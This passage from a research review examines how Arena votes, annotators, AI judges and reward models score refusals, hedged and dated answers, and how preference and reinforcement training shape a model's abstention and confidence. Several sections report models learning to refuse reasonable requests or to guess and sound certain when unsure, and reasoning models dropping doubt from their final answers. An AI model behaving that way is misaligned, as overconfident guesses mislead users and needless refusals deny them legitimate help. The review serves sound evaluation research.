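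*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that refusal was not a strong distinguishing factor in the preference data it examined. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, because a rare trait can matter a lot where it occurs and still explain few votes overall. In Pasch's data, only about 6% of replies were refusals of either kind.

More recent votes are also public. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combines Arena releases from June to August 2024 and April to July 2025 and keeps "both bad" votes separate from ties. Researchers could apply Pasch's classifier, which is also public, to the 2025 votes to see whether users still penalise technical refusals as heavily and how often they reject both replies.

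### What annotators are told

Developers also pay people to rate replies, and some of the instructions they give leave the standard largely to the annotator. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two public datasets. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each reply's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. For MultiPref, four annotators either declare a tie between two replies or choose the better one and say whether it is slightly or significantly better. Both methods produce an overall judgement, so a low rating doesn't show whether the annotator thought a reply was out of date, evasive or too long.

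Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave annotators a more detailed list of ten kinds of error. Three of them apply to the Velmora replies:

| Error | What the annotator looks for | Velmora replies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining a reasonable request | Both refusals |
| Scope | Offering to do something the chatbot can't, such as use the internet | None of the five, but an offer to look up the chief executive would count |
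| Factuality | Stating something factually incorrect | The undated and invented answers |

The refusal criterion doesn't distinguish between refusing to write a product description, which a model can do, and refusing to name a chief executive it has no current information about. An annotator could decide that a request for current information isn't "reasonable" for a model without search, but the wording leaves this unclear. Pointing the user to the company's website doesn't change how the criterion applies.

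The dated answer may be the only one of the five with no error on this list, because it answers the question and is correct for March. But the list has no criterion for outdated information, so an annotator who reads the answer as a claim about December could mark it factually incorrect.

The scoring rule in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) would probably count the dated answer as wrong. Two of the paper's authors scored the replies against an answer key. They counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer or only asked for clarification. If a reply committed to a candidate answer, they scored it on its content. They also recorded whether the wording was hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

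The two scorers agreed well on correctness, at 0.853 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reached only 0.498 on wording at first, but agreed on every reply after rereading the definitions and scoring the wording again. The perfect score may overstate how consistently they judge wording, since they were rescoring the same replies. The first score suggests that even people who know the rules well can disagree about what counts as a hedge.

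A rubric can also favour admitting ignorance. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring honesty from 1 to 5. It gives 3 points to "I don't know", 2 to an entirely wrong answer given without confidence and 1 to an entirely wrong answer given confidently. Both Velmora refusals would then score higher than the undated answer, the reverse of the usual result on Arena. The rubric works only if the evaluator knows that "A" is wrong.

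Companies have published less about the data and rules behind their own products. *Cannot or Should Not?*, a 2024 review by von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, describes developers' training datasets as largely proprietary. Google DeepMind kept the ratings for its Sparrow chatbot private, and OpenAI published only a simplified version of its content policy in a paper on rules for refusals. For an early assistant, Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more helpful and less harmful reply but, according to the review, gave them no clear taxonomy of unsafe or unsupported requests. The 14-point penalty for uncertainty or deflection in the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, may therefore largely reflect the annotators' own ideas of helpfulness.

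### "Cannot" and "should not"

Von Recum and colleagues collected refusals from public training datasets and conversation logs to find out why models refuse. They sorted the reasons into 16 categories in two main groups. "Should not" refusals cite reasons such as the law, privacy or harm, while "cannot" refusals cite something the model lacks. Pasch's technical refusals are roughly the "cannot" group, but von Recum and colleagues divide that group further. It includes missing skills, an inability to handle images or sound, false premises in the question and four kinds of missing information:

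| Missing information | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff | The event happened after the training data ended | The winner of the 2025 World Series, for a model last updated in 2023 |
| Unknown information | Nobody knows or has recorded the answer | The colour of Alexander the Great's eyes |
| Training data limits | The answer existed but wasn't in the training data | The exact model number of a particular laptop |
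| Missing context | The user hasn't supplied something necessary | The nearest restaurant, without a location |

The Velmora question can fit two of these categories. If the training data named A, and B took over later, a refusal belongs under the knowledge cutoff. If the company was too small to appear in the data, it belongs under training data limits. Outsiders can seldom tell which applies, because developers rarely release their training data. Von Recum and colleagues found that annotators often confused the two categories, and they suggest merging the missing-information categories for some purposes. Their own examples put a question about the weather in 2050 under the knowledge cutoff, although by their definitions it should count as unknown information.

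Annotators labelled 8,650 refusals, more than half of them from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The labelled refusals can't be used to estimate what share of refusals in training data result from missing or post-cutoff information, because the researchers found them by searching for replies similar to known refusals, which made common wordings easier to find. The researchers considered an unbiased estimate infeasible because many annotators would have to label a large random sample. Some public datasets also leave out refusals to produce models that don't refuse.

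In Pasch's data from Arena conversations, the classifier found 3,202 technical ("cannot") refusals and 2,655 ethical ones, so technical refusals made up roughly 55% of these two main groups combined. That figure includes every kind of technical limitation.

### How assertive wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group of annotators to rate the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. One likely reason is that annotators can recognise a refusal by reading it but have to do research to find a factual error. Agreement between annotators was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

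Annotators also let one fault affect their judgement of another. The researchers showed them some replies that the model had written for a different prompt. These replies were off topic but should have been as factually accurate as the model's others. Annotators still marked them as factually wrong more often. An annotator who finds a dated answer evasive might also be more likely to call it wrong.

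In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". Annotators judged 1,500 texts, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. The annotators missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones.

Annotators reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without a special instruction, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts. The researchers noticed that these texts tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of this comparison.

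More assertive texts also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the ratings, or better texts may simply sound more assertive. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers acknowledge that their error labels aren't strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction changed the tone of a whole text, a much bigger change than adding "as of March 2026" to one sentence.

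A hedge can help people even if they rate it poorly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI's suggested moves on a board. Hedged advice seemed 27 points less confident than another form of advice, and people who received it accepted wrong moves 21 percentage points less often. The drop in accepted wrong moves was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). If it also occurs with factual questions, a warning that Arena users vote against could still stop a salesperson from writing to the wrong chief executive.

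### Why annotators disagree about refusals

Annotators can disagree even when they all follow the instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref's comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where every annotator chose a tie or had only a slight preference. Annotators strongly preferred opposite replies in 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of the disagreements, which often had more than one cause, and found that differing tastes in length contributed to 38% of those in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

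Differing views of what a model can do contributed to only 4% of the disagreements the researchers read in each dataset. In one example, a user wrote a sum in garbled spelling. One reply said the sum was impossible to evaluate, and the other offered a possible interpretation. An annotator could prefer the first for its caution or the second for making an attempt. The Velmora question presents a similar choice, but the researchers read at most 150 disagreements from each dataset, so the 4% represents at most six cases in each.

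Annotators also disagreed when both replies were refusals, which accounted for 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. In Zhang and colleagues' example, two replies reject the assumption in a loaded question about an ethnic group, but in different ways. Annotators might similarly disagree about the two Velmora refusals, since one may find the pointer helpful and another may see it as padding.

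Refusals are also difficult to classify. When four annotators labelled the reasons for 501 refusals, von Recum and colleagues found that all four agreed on the category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had chosen an unusually varied sample, and many replies gave no clear reason for refusing. Refusals that mentioned a knowledge cutoff were among the clearer ones, and annotators seldom gave them other labels. A refusal that explains what the model lacks is therefore easier to classify, even if Pasch found no significant benefit from making refusals longer.

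Findeis and colleagues found that expert and non-expert annotators in MultiPref both preferred longer replies. The experts' preference was slightly weaker, at 0.30 to 0.32 on the scale used for the Arena votes, compared with 0.37 for the non-experts.

Dataset builders often combine conflicting ratings by taking the majority's choice. If three of four annotators prefer the undated "A" to the dated answer, the dataset records only a win for "A", and a reward model is trained without the fourth annotator's opinion. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples on which annotators disagreed most.

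## How AI judges and reward models rate the same replies

Having people compare replies is slow, so developers often use an AI judge or a reward model instead. Neither replaces a person who has looked up the answer. Most of the judges and reward models tested give lower scores to hedged wording. Their training data may also be out of date and still show, for example, A as the head of Velmora Freight.

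### Two AI judges on the Arena comparisons

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each judge saw the user's prompt and the two replies, without model names or an answer key, and picked the better reply or declared a tie. He reused his earlier classifier to label the refusals and disclaimers.

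Technical refusals won 27% of their comparisons when GPT-4o judged, 24% when Llama 3 did, and 16% when users did. Most of the difference comes from ties rather than from the AI judges being more lenient. Users declared a tie in 39% of these comparisons, GPT-4o in 14% and Llama 3 in 9%. If a judge had exactly the users' preferences but split their ties in the same proportion as the other cases, technical refusals would win about 26% of the time.

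Leaving out ties gives a fairer comparison. The table shows the share of decided comparisons that each kind of reply won:

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical disclaimer | 43% | 47% | 45% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Users and judges differ widely only on ethical refusals. With controls similar to those in the first study, a technical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 20 percentage points when either users or GPT-4o judged, and by 29 when Llama 3 did. An ethical refusal lowered it by 32 points when users judged, but by only 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama 3.

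Those estimates count a tie as a failure to win, so they depend partly on the number of ties. Combining the drop in wins with the rise in losses treats ties evenly. On that measure, the penalty for a technical refusal is 35 points with users, 37 with GPT-4o and 55 with Llama 3, which is the same pattern as before.

Pasch suggests that developers train models to favor refusals made for safety, and that the models then reward such refusals when they act as judges. "I don't have real-time data" shows no ethical caution, so it doesn't get the same reward. This explanation is a guess, because Pasch didn't examine how either judge was trained. Both models date from 2024.

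GPT-4o would rate the two Velmora refusals about the same as users would, and Llama 3 would rate them lower. The dated answer counts as a technical disclaimer, so it would lose about 9 points with users, 6 with GPT-4o and 12 with Llama 3. Repeating the question's wording might help a little more with an AI judge than with users. Across replies of all kinds, a one standard deviation increase in similarity to the prompt raised the win rate by 3 to 4 points with the judges and by less than half a point with users.

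### Adding doubt without changing the answer

Arena replies differ in content as well as wording, so votes on them can't be used to measure how much a hedge alone lowers a reply's rating. To measure this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, had GPT-4o insert phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" into finished answers. The phrases were among those that language models use most, and people checked that the results read naturally.

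In one test, a judge saw a question, a reference answer and a single reply, and marked the reply correct or incorrect. In the other, it had no reference answer and had to pick the correct reply from a pair. The first column of results below covers correct answers written by GPT-4. Each cell shows the figure for plain wording, then the figure when a hedge was added to the correct reply only.

| Judge | Marks a correct answer correct | Picks the correct reply from a pair |
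|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0%, 47.8% | 77.0%, 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8%, 91.8% | 88.5%, 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6%, 77.4% | 77.3%, 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5%, 88.5% | 92.9%, 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7%, 73.7% | 93.3%, 88.3% |

Hedging counted against the correct reply in nine of the ten cases. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many hedged answers that matched the reference answer it was given. Confident phrases usually counted against replies too, but less than hedging did.

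Hedging can reverse an AI judge's ranking of two models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's replies, it won only 22.8%.

People did better when they had the reference answer. Three annotators graded 100 plain answers with 87.3% accuracy, and three others graded hedged versions of the same answers with 87.0% accuracy. Arena users have no reference answer, which may be one reason hedging loses votes there.

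Some of the inserted phrases can suggest that the reply isn't answering, as well as express doubt. One reply begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge could reasonably decide that it doesn't commit to an answer. It would also be unclear under FreshQA's rules whether it does. Part of the drop may therefore reflect an unclear rule about what counts as answering.

A judge without a reference answer also has some reason to distrust hedged answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a judge that relies on hedges to find errors will miss most errors.

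The judges in the hedging experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may handle hedges better. The experiment also didn't include dated phrases such as "As of March 2026", which expresses less doubt than "I'm not sure" and which a judge might penalise less.

### Reward models and hedged answers

Experiments on reward models gave similar results. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confidently worded ones 0.82 and uncertain ones −1.86. If the standard formula for converting scores to preferences applies, a gap of 5.9 points means raters would choose the plain statement over the uncertain one more than 99% of the time. In the datasets examined, human raters were also biased against uncertain wording, but not in favour of confident wording.

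*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which the replies were identical except for a confidence score at the end. The reward models consistently gave higher ratings to replies with higher confidence scores, whether the replies were good or bad.

More recently, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a public leaderboard. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the replies like this:

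plain and right ≥ hedged and right ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ plain and wrong

This ranking matches the one in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, except that it leaves out refusals. All five reward models departed from it by preferring plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at choosing right answers over wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged.

The undated and dated answers about Velmora Freight both name A, so a reward model can distinguish them only by their wording. If it penalizes the date and warning as a hedge, it will score the undated answer higher, whether or not B has taken over.

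### When the judge's own knowledge is out of date

*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), points out that a judge without a reference answer does badly on subjects it knows little about. The problem is worse for current events, because the judge may have learned an answer that is now out of date.

A judge whose training data also end in March 2026 is likely to rate the undated "A" above a correct "B" from a model that searched the web. The judge has no evidence that anything has changed since March, so the warning in the dated answer also looks unnecessary.

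An answer key that lists B should fix this if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the hedging experiment, tested whether judges do. It replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and had 13 judges grade replies with SimpleQA's grading prompt. A reply that matched the wrong reference should have passed, even if the judge would otherwise have marked it incorrect. Some replacements were random names or values of the same type, and others were plausible alternatives written by GPT-5.

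The next table shows how often five of the judges passed matching replies to FreshQA questions:

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.2% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.8% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Some random replacements were absurd, such as one from another set of questions in which the reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A judge that rejects a reply matching that reference breaks its instructions, but the rejection is not unreasonable. The plausible replacements are more like B succeeding A, and GPT-4o still rejected one in five of the replies that matched them.

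Lee and colleagues found that using a larger judge model didn't solve the problem. The results are much more encouraging for GPT-5 and the thinking version of Qwen3, which reasons before answering, and evaluators can now use judges like these. Asking an older model to reason first isn't a reliable substitute. It helped GPT-4o with plausible replacements but made it slightly worse with random ones on the FreshQA questions.

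The judges overrode the reference least often on questions whose answers change fast, perhaps because they had weaker beliefs about those answers. They overrode it more often when the replacement was a famous person. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed, the problem almost disappeared. A question about a small company like Velmora Freight should therefore be easier to judge than one about a well-known scientific fact.

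The errors were also lopsided. When the reference had changed, GPT-4o correctly rejected replies that gave the original answer 94.0% of the time with random replacements and 99.3% with plausible ones. If the key lists B, the main danger is that such a judge rejects both "A" and "B". It would seldom reward "A" unless it had no key or an old one:

| What the judge has | Undated "A" | "B", found by searching |
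|---|---|---|
| No key, and training data to March 2026 | Probably accepts it | Probably rejects it |
| A key listing B, which it follows | Rejects it | Accepts it |
| A key listing B, which it overrides | Usually still rejects it | Rejects it |
| An old key listing A | Accepts it | Rejects it |

### When the judge trusts an incomplete record

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found the opposite problem, in which judges trusted a supplied record too much. They studied RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, which newer versions often replace. A question asked which document specified something on a given date, and the answer cited an RFC that another had already replaced. They showed the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, but removed any sentence saying that one replaced the other. The judge had to notice that the cited RFC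 was out of date.

With a correct record of replacements, all four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges' catches on those 24 were as follows:

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
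|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In most of the cases a judge missed, it passed the answer without objection. The statement "no replacement recorded" misled the judges although it was true. Deleting a second random set of entries produced similar drops, although half of its 24 cases were the same as in the first set.

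A company register can fail in the same way. If it hasn't yet recorded B's appointment, it still shows A as chief executive. A judge that has both the register and a news report about B might accept "A" without mentioning the conflict.

When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma regained most of the correct detections it had lost. But false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 documents had been replaced when a newer one had only updated them, compared with none when it trusted the record. Shah and colleagues conclude that the judges went back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record.

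Judges rejected a wrong reference in one study but accepted a faulty record in another, probably because they had strong prior knowledge of Mowgli's enemies and little of which internet standard replaced which. Neither study tests this explanation. If it is right, a judge scoring answers about current events could reject a correct update when its recall of the old answer is strong, and accept a false one when its recall is weak.

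### When a judge mistakes an answer for a refusal

A judge that counts abstentions has a simpler task, since it doesn't have to know who runs Velmora Freight, but it still makes mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are abstentions, and the judge correctly labels 88% of the abstentions and 88% of the answers. It will label 176 abstentions correctly and mislabel 96 answers as abstentions, so more than a third of the replies it counts as abstentions will be answers.

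Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) checked for this kind of error in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa and used a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to help identify refusals. Three people then read 500 replies that it had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, 136 of them (27.2%) contained a real answer. The readers agreed almost perfectly, so the replies weren't especially hard for people to classify.

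One typical mistake involved a reply that contained both an admission of lacking specific data and the words "but if I had to estimate, I would say 3". The dated answer similarly combines an admission with an answer. Treating it as a refusal would be a mistake under CRAG's rules and would probably raise its score from −1 to 0, but it does count as an abstention under AbstentionBench's rules.

The judge's mistakes affected some models more than others. Zahraei and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions than harmless ones. Correcting the judge's labels reduced the average gap only from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points, but for one model that tended to write long, hedged replies, the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9. The uncorrected labels would have made that model look unusually prone to refuse.

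These figures come from a small judge and questions about values, and the readers checked only replies labelled as refusals. They don't give an error rate for a stronger judge grading replies about prices or office-holders. An evaluator can measure that rate by having people label a few hundred of the benchmark's own replies, including plenty of dated answers.

### Giving the judge better information

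The easiest remedy is to tell the judge today's date. A judge that knows it is December 2026 still can't tell that B has taken over, but it can work out that its information about A may be nine months old and understand why the dated answer includes a warning. None of these experiments tests whether stating the date changes the grades. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models often repeat a stated date without adjusting their grammar to it, so stating the date may not be enough. More encouragingly, the judges in the RFC study could compare dates when they were given all of them, and almost never objected to an old document when the question concerned a date before its replacement.

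*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes an AI judge that has no reference answer and first grades a reply from memory. If the judge is too uncertain, it gets the top three results of a web search and grades the reply again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict. The researchers set both uncertainty limits using questions with known answers, to keep the share of wrong verdicts among those given below a chosen level.

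With that level at 20%, the judge Qwen3-8B could give a verdict on only 7% of one set of questions from memory, but on 82% when it could also search. At the stricter level of 5%, no judge gave a verdict on more than 21% of the answers in any test. Searching made the judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

This method can fail on questions about the present because the judge searches only when its confidence is low. A judge with high confidence in an outdated answer will accept it without searching. Badshah and colleagues used standard question sets that weren't designed around recent changes, so their limits on errors may not hold for facts that have changed since the judge's cutoff. Evaluators should make the judge search on every question about the present, regardless of its confidence.

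A current reference answer is better still, if the judge follows it. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop in accuracy on the FreshQA questions with random replacements from 32.8 to 21.5 points. Choosing a judge such as GPT-5 helped far more than changing the instructions. The reference should also include the date someone last checked it. If a record may have gaps, the evaluator should say so and expect some false alarms as a result.

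Even a judge that knows about B needs a rule for grading a reply that correctly says A held the post in March. An evaluator could write: "Accept a dated answer if the person held the post on that date and the reply warns that this may have changed. Do not lower the grade because of the warning." This rule removes the ambiguity if the judge can check the date against a history of office-holders, but it may not remove the bias against hedges. In the experiment with inserted phrases, better prompts made judges more consistent but did not fully solve the problem.

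Reward models are harder to correct this way, because they usually see only the prompt and the reply and return a score. Fein and colleagues instead changed the models' internal calculations. They compared a reward model's internal state for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the model scored the reply. This reduced the bias against hedging in all five models, and their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

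After the correction, the reward models still preferred plain wording on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but preferred hedged wording where they ranked them wrongly. That would suit the Velmora question if it extended to facts that changed after training, which the researchers didn't test. The correction also needs tuning for each model. In a related test, the researchers measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and its accuracy. At full strength, the correction raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

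## What training on these scores does to a model

When a developer trains a model on the judgements of raters or reward models, the model learns to avoid refusals and hedges because they get lower scores. Training on an answer key has a different effect, which depends mainly on the score given to "I don't know".

### From votes to a reward

The formula given earlier for turning a gap between two scores into a chance of winning is the Bradley–Terry model. Developers use it in reverse to get the scores from the choices:

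r(x) − r(y) = ln(wins of *x* over *y* / losses of *x* to *y*)

Applied to Pasch's Chatbot Arena votes, with ties left out, the formula gives a rough reward for each kind of reply:

| Kind of reply | Velmora replies | Wins | Losses | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Undated, invented | 36% | 33% | +0.09 |
| Technical disclaimer | Dated | 30% | 39% | −0.26 |
| Technical refusal | Bare refusal, refusal with a pointer | 16% | 46% | −1.06 |

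With these rewards, raters who chose a winner would prefer the undated answer to a refusal about 76% of the time, and the dated answer to a refusal about 69%.

These numbers are only an illustration. Each kind of reply faced a different mix of opponents, so the three rewards don't have exactly the same zero point. A real reward model also scores a reply's text, not its category, so it could rate one refusal well above another. The votes don't record which replies were true, so the +0.09 covers correct, outdated and invented answers.

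If training on these rewards works perfectly, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the original model refuses the Velmora question 40% of the time and gives the dated and undated answers 30% of the time each. The rewards above would change those shares as follows:

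| Reply | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated answer | 30% | 47% | 61% | 97% |
| Dated answer | 30% | 33% | 30% | 3% |
| Refusal | 40% | 20% | 8% | Under 0.01% |

With a strong penalty, the model gives the dated answer slightly more often and refuses slightly less often. With a weak penalty, it gives the undated answer almost every time, although raters only slightly preferred that answer to the dated one.

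A model can earn more of this reward in three ways. It can answer questions it used to refuse despite knowing the answer, which helps users. It can sound sure when it isn't. Or it can add a caveat and answer anyway, which earns 0.8 points more than refusing. Unless raters check the answers, the reward doesn't distinguish answers the model knows from confident guesses. Training on votes like these should therefore make a model refuse less and sound more certain, whether or not it knows more.

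### What each stage of training does

Kirichenko and colleagues used Tülu 3 to test how training changes abstention. Tülu 3 is an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and instructions whose results a program can check.

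Abstention recall mostly rose during the first two stages, except on questions that leave out necessary details, where it fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The third stage lowered recall. The results were consistent in a larger version of the model.

So the preference stage didn't reduce abstention, although the Arena votes suggest it would. One possible reason is that AbstentionBench counts a caveated answer as an abstention, so a model that switches from refusing to giving answers with a caveat about their date keeps its score. Tülu's preference data may also reward different things from Arena votes. Results from a single model family can't show what preference training does in general.

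Moon found that models became more overconfident after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose in all four training recipes tested, by an average of 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The models put more probability on the option they already favoured, but became no better or worse at giving right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. A simple rescaling of the probabilities removed most of the increase in overconfidence. Preference training can therefore teach a model to use caveats more often while also making it more certain of its answers.

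The drop in the third stage fits the break-even rule, under which guessing always raises the expected score if wrong answers lose no points. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found that this kind of training could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making unanswerable problems 10% of the training data largely restored the refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

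The habit may also spread to tasks outside the training data. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a study in which reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools that weren't available, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the models having learned a general policy of always producing an answer. If so, training on mathematics could make a model more likely to guess the name of Velmora's chief executive.

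### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models each was built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but left it out of their final answers. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy on mathematics and science problems but left its abstention the same or worse.

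As Ravikumar points out, the 24% is an average over only two pairs of models. Both reasoning models learned by imitating chains of thought that other models had written, so the figure doesn't directly measure the effect of reinforcement learning. The judge's prompt, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces, includes the label that shows whether the model should have abstained, which could bias its grading towards that label in unclear cases.

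Tests on newer models have mostly produced similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. Half of the test questions came from AbstentionBench and half from a set of school mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary number. The prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

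All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. Overall, the ordinary versions showed the opposite pattern, driven by four of the six pairs. Part of this difference may come from the reasoning models answering more questions correctly, which isn't a fault. But they also typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chains of thought, then kept reasoning and sometimes answered anyway.

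Thakur and colleagues' evidence is closer to the Velmora case because their unanswerable Minecraft questions concern features added after the models' training data ended. They ran 13 models with thinking turned on and off, without changing the training. Without retrieved documents, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in eight models, by 14 points on average, and significantly raised it in none. When a model abstained correctly only with thinking off, with thinking on it most often denied that the feature existed.

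That result changes if the grading rule counts denials as abstentions. The effect of thinking also differed between models when they had retrieved documents. In medicine, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that Qwen models abstained only slightly less with thinking turned on.

### A reward with three levels

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding refusals and errors equally. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. CRAG uses the same scheme, under which guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

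They trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each question several times. The method compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model attempts the Velmora question four times, refusing twice and answering "A" once and "C" once, and the key lists B. If the only rewards are 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all four attempts score −1, so their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Adding a third reward of 0 for refusals gives the refusals an advantage of +1 and the wrong names an advantage of −1.

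The same reward discourages refusals when the model knows the answer. If four attempts at an easier question produce two right answers, one wrong answer and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is about −0.3. No one has to label in advance which questions the model should refuse.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on CRAG without any retrieved documents:

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
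|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Trained to imitate correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The two versions trained with a reward differ only in how the reward treated refusals, so comparing them shows the effect of that treatment more clearly than comparing finished products does. The version that always answered got 4.1 points more right and 40.9 points more wrong than the version trained with the three-level reward, so the three-level reward avoided about ten wrong answers for each right one it gave up. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the ratio was only about five to one.

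Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, this time giving Llama retrieved documents. Awarding half a point for each abstention raises the break-even probability to 75%. The model then declined 33.7% of questions instead of 24.0%, but its right answers fell by 6.1 percentage points and its wrong answers by only 3.6. Deducting half a point for each abstention lowers the break-even probability to 25%, and the model declined only 15.4% of questions.

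The choice of grader mattered even more than the size of the reward. When a simple matching rule replaced the AI judge, the model abstained on almost everything and got almost no questions right. A strict rule probably rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the answer key, so the model earns more reward by abstaining than by answering. An unreliable judge or an outdated key could distort training in the same way.

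The gain carried over to three other sets of factual questions and to school mathematics, where the model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. An older method trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it never answers correctly in 256 attempts. A model trained this way on CRAG declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, although the original model could solve most of them.

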